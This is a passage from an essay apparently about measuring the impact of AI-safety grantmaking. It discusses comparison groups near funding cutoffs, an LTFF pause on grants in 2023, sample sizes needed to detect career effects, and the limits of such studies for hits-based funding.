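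This candor is useful, but Richardson chose the grants himself and didn't compare them with projects that regrantors had turned down. ChinaTalk also had other funding, and interest in Chinese AI was growing quickly. Without a similar newsletter that applied and got nothing to compare it with, we can't tell how many of the 25,000 new subscribers came because of the grant.

A commenter suggested that the Future Fund compare projects just above and just below the cutoff. To do this, a funder would need to record ratings before the decision, keep track of people who left the field, and have the results judged by people who didn't know which projects were funded.

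The LTFF may once have created a suitable comparison group by accident. In 2023, when it was unsure of its future income, it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants above its funding bar, according to a comment on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*. If some of those projects never got the money, someone could compare them with the projects just above them.

Most funds would struggle to find enough people for such a study. Suppose 30% of funded applicants and 20% of similar refused ones are working on AI safety three years later. A study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Only some of the LTFF's 820 or so grants were close decisions. If the true figures were 40% and 20%, about 80 people in each group would be enough.

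Even a large study of close decisions could miss the rare successes that matter most to a hits-based funder. If one grant in 200 produces most of the value, a group of 80 grantees will probably include none of those successes, and the study could make light vetting look wasteful when it isn't. Funders could pool their records to get larger groups, but they would first have to agree on a common rating scale.
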